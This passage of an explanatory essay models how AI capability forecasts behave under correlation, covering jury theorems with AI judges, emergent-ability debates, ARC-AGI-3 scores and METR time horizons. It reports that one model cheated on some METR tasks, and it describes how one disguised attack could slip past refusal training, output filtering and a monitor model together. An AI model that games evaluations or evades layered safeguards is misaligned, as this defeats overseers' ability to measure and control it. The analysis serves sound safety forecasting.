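Y is the shared factor and Zᵢ is the random factor specific to component i. Y and all the Zᵢ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square roots keep the variance of each score at 1 and make the correlation between any two scores equal to ρ. In Vasicek's version, the score reflects the value of a borrower's assets, and the loan defaults if that value falls too low. Here, a component succeeds if its score exceeds a cutoff, which we set so that each component succeeds with probability p.

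Write N for the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ for its inverse. The chance that at least a share x of the components succeed then follows in four steps:

1. Hold Y fixed. Only the separate luck of each component remains, so the components are independent again. Each succeeds with probability q(Y) = N((N⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Y)/√(1 − ρ)).
2. When there are very many components, the share that succeed is almost exactly q(Y), by the law of large numbers.
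3. The whole therefore succeeds if q(Y) is at least x, which means that Y is at least (√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p))/√ρ.
4. Y has a normal distribution, so the probability of this is:

P = N((N⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x))/√ρ)

The table applies the formula to a danger line that a system crosses when at least 75% of a very large number of components succeed.

| Average component probability p | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
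|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | almost 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | almost 0 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | almost 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

When the components are independent, the probability that the system crosses the danger line jumps from near 0 to near 1 as p passes 0.75, but when their correlation is 0.3, it rises gradually over the whole range of p. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence in the correlated case would dismiss the danger at p = 0.6, where the probability of crossing is 29%, and would treat crossing as certain at p = 0.8, where the system has a 31% chance of staying below the line.

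Correlation makes the rise in P less steep. At a correlation of 0.3, P goes from 10% to 90% as p rises from 0.45 to 0.90, a window of about 45 percentage points. Adding components does not narrow this window, because the shared factor does not average out. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the window is 26 points, about as wide as for a threshold of 15 out of 20 independent components. If errors halve every four months, crossing the window takes about ten months at a correlation of 0.3, compared with less than one month for a threshold of 750 out of 1,000 independent components.

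The formula's ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between actual successes. When p is 0.5, a ρ of 0.3 produces a correlation of about 0.19 between the successes of any two components. So a fairly weak tendency to succeed together is enough to flatten the curve.

The model gives every component the same p and every pair the same ρ. Vasicek compared it with simulations of an actual bank portfolio of 479 loans, with very different sizes and default risks and fourteen common factors. The formula still fitted the simulated losses reasonably well. For a finite number n of equal components, Vasicek's approximate correction replaces ρ with ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With 100 components, this raises a ρ of 0.3 only to 0.307.

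Under the all-steps rule, P for a chain of n steps is the average of q(Y)^n over all values of Y. The large-n formula doesn't help here, because at least one fallible step is certain to fail in an endless chain. If ten steps each succeed with probability 0.8 and have a correlation of 0.3, they all succeed with probability about 0.28, compared with 0.11 under independence. When p and ρ are both 0.5, P can be worked out by hand because q(Y) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Ten steps then all succeed with probability 1/11, about 93 times the 1/1,024 under independence.

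### A flatter forecast and a more extreme outcome

Correlation flattens the forecaster's curve, but it also makes it more likely that nearly all the components succeed or nearly all fail. If the average component probability p is 0.7 and there are 100 independent components, the share that succeed falls between about 67% and 73% half the time. With very many components and a correlation of 0.3, the share is below 57% a quarter of the time and above 86% another quarter. Above a correlation of 0.5, the distribution becomes U-shaped, so the most likely results are near-total failure and near-total success. As the correlation approaches 1, all the components succeed together with probability p or fail together with probability 1 − p.

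Lenders have to hold capital against such extremes. In one of Vasicek's examples, each loan has a 1% chance of default and the correlation is 0.4. The lender expects to lose 1% of the portfolio, but to keep the chance of running out of capital at or below 0.1%, it must be able to absorb a loss of nearly a third of the portfolio. That loss is 11 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 if losses were normally distributed.

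The implications for an AI system depend on where the shared factor comes from. It may be a fixed property of the model that nobody has measured yet, such as how well the model recovers from mistakes. In that case, a forecast of 47% reflects a lack of knowledge, and tests on a few dozen components can quickly move it towards 0 or 1. The forecast may rise slowly over several model generations and then change abruptly when the test results arrive, even though each model's true ability was fixed before anyone tested it.

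The shared factor may instead vary between attempts, for example when everything depends on whether the model happens to choose a good plan at the start. More testing then leaves the forecast near 47%. Evaluators can better tell the two cases apart by checking how closely repeated runs of an agent agree.

### Juries that share their evidence

The best-known argument for combining many fallible judgments has the same weakness, because it assumes the judgments are independent. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that decides by majority, which is a k-of-n rule with k just above half of n. If every juror is more likely to be right than wrong and their votes are independent, the chance of a correct verdict approaches certainty as the jury grows.

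A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, but it does not make their votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, jurors who hear the same witness tend to be right together when the witness is honest and wrong together when the witness lies. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the defendant's guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a real courtroom, shared evidence comes between the defendant's guilt or innocence and the votes, and adding jurors cannot correct misleading evidence.

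Considering each set of common causes separately might restore independence, but it undermines Condorcet's other assumption, that jurors are right more often than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of cases with a convincing but lying witness, in which jurors are probably wrong more often than right. It sets out a weaker theorem, which assumes only that jurors face favourable circumstances more often than equally unfavourable ones. Larger juries are still better under this theorem, but their accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral, a total that is usually below 1.

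The one-factor model leads to the same conclusion. Under majority rule, x is one half and the formula reduces to N(N⁻¹(p)/√ρ). If each juror is right 60% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, even a very large jury is right only 68% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine AI models from seven developers as the jurors. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. At their individual error rates, independent judges would all have been right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one.

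Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. In the one-factor model, this φ corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.6, twice the value in the worked example. Differences in how hard the items were for all judges explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy when items were divided into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten levels. On other datasets, including one that asked which of two responses was better, the panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

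Kohli found that even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items. The items were language puzzles on which people often disagree, so the numbers may not carry over to safety testing. But it is still a mistake to treat several reassuring safety results as separate evidence if the tests share a flaw, such as giving the model weak tools.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have had to deal with shared factors because safety systems rely on redundancy. A nuclear plant has several pumps for an essential job so that it can survive losing one. The danger follows an all-steps rule because it arises only if every pump fails. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 times the operators need it. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million times.

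A *common-cause failure* is one in which a single cause, such as a maintenance error or debris in the water, disables several components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate the chance of this. They count the failure events in a group of m redundant components and calculate the share in which exactly k components failed from the same cause:

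αₖ = nₖ/(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

About 1.07% of failure events in motor-driven pumps disable two at once. At that rate, the two pumps above would both fail about 21 times in a million instead of once.

The share also depends on the cause. It is 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or vibration, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for design faults. As plants have become more reliable, recorded common-cause events have fallen from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues expect the scarcity of data to make the estimates harder to produce.

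An AI developer might combine three safeguards by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and having a second model monitor the conversation. If each safeguard misses one attack in 100 and they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. But if one attack in 10,000 uses a disguise that fools all three, at least 100 in a million get through.

### How far AI abilities rise together

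The best available evidence on whether AI abilities have a shared factor comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests of particular skills. Researchers compare many models' scores and find the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If it captures most of the variation, a model's result on one test is a good predictor of its results on the others.

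Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to a leaderboard from July 2026. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, which count the same model more than once if it appears at different reasoning settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half, probably in part because its benchmarks are more varied and include tests of vision, computer use and game playing.

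These percentages are not directly comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including the quirks and measurement errors of individual tests, while a factor model estimates those separately. Zhu also fitted a factor model, whose leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share.

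Progress over time inflates all these figures. Newer models are better at almost everything, so even unrelated skills would look connected in a sample that spans several years. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. Removing the time trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's data, and the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's. The size of the second drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. A substantial shared factor probably remains after the adjustment, so a model that beats expectations for its release date on one test tends to beat them on others.

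Benchmark scores do not always rise and fall together. Epoch AI found a second, weaker component that it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that scores on difficult mathematics and science still moved together, as did scores on coding and simple arithmetic. The science scores moved in the opposite direction to the coding and arithmetic scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that a single capability number predicts most scores well but misses some specialisation.

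Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening. The first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after models trained to reason at length arrived. But the last group contains only four models, and Zhu's larger and later sample still has one dominant factor. Zhu found that three factors predicted scores on tests of professional and multi-step work slightly better than a simple average of the other benchmarks, explaining 81% of the variation compared with 77%. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

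These correlations can't serve as ρ for the steps of an attack, because they compare whole test scores across different models. They do suggest that component probabilities rise together from one model generation to the next, which makes a crossing steeper. If every step of a 20-step attack improves from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of completing it rises from 12% to 36%, but if only ten steps improve, it rises to 21%. Shared progress can also carry a model over several danger lines at about the same time. Correlation flattens the curve only when it concerns something that varies between attempts or that the forecaster doesn't know, such as how far an untested model will depart from the trend.

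It is also unclear why the general factor exists. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, though Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If the deep explanation is right, a weak step in an attack should improve along with the rest even if no developer works on it. If the contingent one is right, a step that developers neglect could hold down the aggregate for years, then improve quickly once someone has a commercial reason to train for it.

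## Whether sudden jumps in test scores are real

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. The dispute matters for danger lines because a jump in a score may come from an abrupt change in the model or from a scoring rule that turns gradual change into a jump.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On an arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and then its score jumped. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer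 did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Extrapolation could fail badly. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test without the changes they had suggested, mainly because it was larger. But size was not the only factor. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

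Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that a test which gives credit only for perfect answers can hide small improvements until they add up to fully correct answers. On six tasks, they found that larger models assigned higher probability to the correct answer even while their scores stayed near chance. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

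### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned the objection into a simple model and tested it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The argument follows the chance of getting each token right:

1. Suppose the model's loss per token, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct token, falls smoothly with its number of parameters N. They use L = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.
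2. The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−L), which also rises smoothly.
3. If an answer has n tokens and the test requires all of them, accuracy is about p^n, or exp(−nL). This is the all-steps rule with tokens as the steps.
4. If the test counts mistakes instead, the expected number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p), which falls smoothly.

Step 3 assumes that mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say this assumption is false but accurate enough to reproduce the published curves. The table shows the effect when each fourfold increase in size halves the loss, a rate chosen only for illustration.

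| Relative size | Loss per token | One token right | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | almost 0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 0.03% | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 2% | 0.9 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 14% | 0.5 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 37% | 0.2 |

On the 20-token task, the two smallest models seem to lack the ability altogether. But exact-match scoring alone doesn't produce a sudden jump. Raising success on a chain of steps from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold drop in errors per step, which would take a model about 480 times larger at the rate shown in the table.

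Schaeffer and colleagues therefore add two more causes. A test with a few hundred questions is too small to distinguish a success rate of 0.03% from zero, and researchers had few large models to plot. The GPT-3 models available to them had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. At the table's rate, the 26-fold gap between the last two would raise accuracy from 10% to 64%, with no model in between to test.

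"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps depend on the scoring method, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

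"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed signs of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when its answers were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's stated probabilities.

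The explanation for the arithmetic result doesn't apply to the multiple-choice one, because choosing an option involves no chain of tokens. The model gets full credit once the right option becomes its most probable one, so the jump comes from a cutoff, as it does at a danger line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that many benchmarks work this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately by changing how they scored image classifiers. The classifiers improved smoothly with size, but when a model got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

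Schaeffer told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that the result could perhaps put one worry about larger models to rest. The paper makes a more limited claim, that some reported jumps appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### What partial credit can miss

Some jumps remain even with smooth scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the model's overall training loss fell below a certain level. Using the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, so whether a jump disappears seems to depend on the task as well as the scoring.

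*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the total change in score by the median change between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total change is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the result is 8.5. This is below the cutoff for emergence, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

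Partial credit can also misjudge how close a model is to the right answer. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11, which makes 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so a digit-by-digit measure scores them equally, even though 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. Researchers can nearly always find a measure that rises smoothly, but it may have little to do with learning the task.

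Another reply, more important for danger lines, is that real tasks often allow no partial credit. An exploit with one wrong memory address usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people care about. If the concern is a model that carries out an attack alone, that measure is the chance that the whole attack works. A steep rise in that chance is a real change in the danger, even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Partial-credit scores are still useful for predicting the rise, and they measure the danger better when a person can fix the model's mistakes.

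It can be hard to tell where a jump comes from, as a Korean benchmark shows. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote questions that require a chain of steps, such as working out a person's zodiac sign from clues about age and the forms of speech people use with each other. Across 19 models, scores stayed near zero until training used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and then rose sharply. Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the accuracy at each step of all but the five best models. The line predicted the stronger models' accuracy well at every intermediate step but failed at the final one.

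The last step of a zodiac question is a simple division, which weak models can do, so Son and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain. This is plausible but doesn't quite fit the results, because accumulating errors should make the straight line fit gradually worse from step to step, and instead it fails all at once at the last step. Each of the two question types has only 50 questions, so one extra correct answer raises a model's score by two points. Son and colleagues expect that splitting the problems into smaller steps would make the trends straight throughout, but they did not test this.

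### Identical training with different luck

Most plots of ability against size show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers. They kept the data and settings the same and changed only the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40.

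At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size could easily have seen a jump too.

Suppose the chance that training succeeds rises steadily across four successive model sizes, from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. With one model trained at each size, there is a 54% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success. There is also a 39% chance that some larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, which would look like a puzzling step backwards.

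The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a smooth measure that still penalises a single bad mistake, so they are not an effect of exact-match scoring. The study did find one abrupt change with size. No model with fewer than three layers learned the task well, but at three layers a successful cluster appeared. Most models succeeded only at a larger size, so the visible jump came later than the real one.

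Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers took a small existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced parts of its final layers with random values, and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached 25% or more. MMLU questions have four options, so a model can get 25% by guessing, and the main difference was whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format. The split is real, but it is weak evidence about how models acquire more dangerous skills.

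If dangerous abilities do behave this way, a gradual change in the odds is not very reassuring. A developer usually trains one model of a given size, and that model either has the ability or lacks it. If it lacks the ability, that is only weak evidence that the next model will lack it too, since a second training run at the same size could produce a model that has it.

### Breaks inside the model

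The same randomness appears within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of small language models with saved versions from throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring saved versions. Larger models reached this point earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds.

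They traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Repeating a sequence requires one head that attends to the previous token and another that copies the token that came next last time. When they transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump to the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the missing ability. This is good evidence that something inside the model changed quickly, because the measure was a probability and the intervention tested the cause.

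The ability also depends on an all-steps rule inside the model, because each head is of little use without the other. So a jump can involve both an abrupt internal change and aggregation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which many heads learn such copying gradually and the sharp change comes only from their combined effect. It concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows how to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's workings. A smooth overall loss does not rule out jumps either, because many small jumps at different times can average out to a smooth curve.

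Lubana and colleagues offer a theory of what causes such breaks. They trained models on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties each thing can have. For example, a telephone cannot walk. Once a model had learned the grammar and these rules, it suddenly began to improve at several narrower tasks at once. They suggest using the word "emergence" only when several tasks improve together and the model is learning a structure that the tasks share.

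Their explanation borrows from percolation, the study of when scattered links join up into a large network. One can draw the language as a network that links each thing to its properties. In a random network with E things and K properties, the links form small, separate clusters until there are about √(E × K) links. Beyond that, one large cluster forms. With 100 things and 10,000 properties, this happens at about 1,000 links out of a million possible. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicted how the point of sudden improvement would move when they changed the structure of the data.

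This break is real because the network's structure changes, but it is also an aggregation effect, because the links arrive one by one and hardly any matters on its own. The main doubt is whether learning an artificial language resembles the way large models learn from ordinary text.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for an internal transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespeare letter by letter. With each of five different seeds, the model shifted from fragments to whole words after around 230 to 250 passes through training. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, while its training loss showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong argue that the shift cannot be an effect of scoring because their statistics are continuous. But those statistics depend on counts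 of words with every letter right, so the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues still applies. On its own, this study is weak evidence that sudden jumps are real, and the experiments on Pythia are much stronger evidence.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

A recent jump involves the strongest models instead of small ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced the test in March. At that time, people could solve every game, while the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. In November, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%.

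The scoring rule makes such a rise steeper. Each level's score is the square of the player's efficiency compared with a good human player, so a model that needs twice as many moves gets 25% and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A model could finish the first level of almost a third of the games, taking twice as many moves as the human player, and score only 0.5%. A model that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the human player would score 63%. Much of the early progress therefore barely shows in the scores, though a model still had to improve a great deal to get from 0.5% to 63%.

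Scores also depend on the test set-up. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, for example by storing its notes between moves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness to 99.9% with OpenAI's. The gap persisted with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

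Constantin's title is too strong, because OpenAI's harness cannot explain the rise from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC Prize's own set-up. Even that comparison may not be exact, since the March test carried a model's whole reply forward to the next move, while the standard harness in September let the model choose which notes to keep. A harness also does not help on every game. In the March paper, one built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

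The gap between set-ups matters as much for a danger line as the jump between models. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and the line were at 90%, the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would be below the line on the standard set-up and above it on the adapted one.

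## How an agent's success falls as tasks get longer

The all-steps rule implies that an agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, should fail more often as tasks get longer. The best-known data on this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR summarises each model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The time horizon comes from a curve showing how steeply success falls with task length, and researchers disagree about what explains the curve's shape.

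### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has based most of its published figures on a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program checks each answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task typically gets about four human attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacks valid human times for 29% of tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR scores only whether it succeeds, not how long it takes.

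METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit that model. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which P is 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

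Horizons have since become too long for the task suite to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its measured horizon depended on how those runs were scored. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

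*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a larger suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

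The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, and correcting for that would lower the horizons. The choice of curve also affects the estimates, especially away from the middle of the curve. In a research note, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

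A horizon can also jump when ability barely changes. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A modest improvement is therefore enough to move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, though both are tenfold increases.

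### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It assumes a constant *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing at the next step or minute, given no failure so far. Time here again means human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 49% of two-hour tasks and 24% of four-hour tasks.

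The model applies the all-steps rule to minutes instead of steps, with each minute carrying the same independent risk of failure. The chance of completing an hour's work is therefore the same whether the hour is divided into six parts or sixty. Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to get through two days in a row. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

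If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first set of results, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 fits less well.

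People didn't fit the pattern either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. Another possibility is that the human data mixed people of different ability.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

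Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

P = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1, as for a machine part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall but not a lower κ.

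This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard, because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord put the typical shape at about 0.6. The table shows what the curves imply for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| Curve | One eighth of the 50% horizon | Half | Twice | Eight times |
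|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 92% | 71% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 82% | 63% | 35% | 9% |
| METR's curve for GPT-5 | 84% | 64% | 36% | 16% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 (people) | 73% | 58% | 41% | 22% |

A lower shape parameter makes the success curve flatter, so the agent fails more often at short tasks and succeeds more often at very long ones than it would under a constant hazard.

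We can't tell from the data which of the flatter curves is right. Of the 14 language models Hamilton compared, the Weibull curve fitted seven better and METR's curve the other seven. The two curves nearly agree between about 20% and 80% success, where most of the information is, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is about a twentieth of METR's. An estimate of when an agent becomes highly reliable at a dangerous task therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on the data.

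### Easy and hard tasks on the same curve

METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, so the curve mixes what happens during a task with how tasks differ from each other. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) shows that the curve therefore can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, perhaps because it has already dealt with the difficult part, even when the shape is below 1.

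Suppose there are two kinds of task, equally common at every length. An agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard kind and 8 hours on the easy kind, with a constant hazard on each. Its average success rate is 58% at one hour, 45% at two hours, 36% at four and 25% at eight. If we treated all the tasks as one kind, the risk of failure would appear to be 42% in the first hour, 23% in the second and about 11% an hour over the next two. The apparent risk falls because almost all the successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks.

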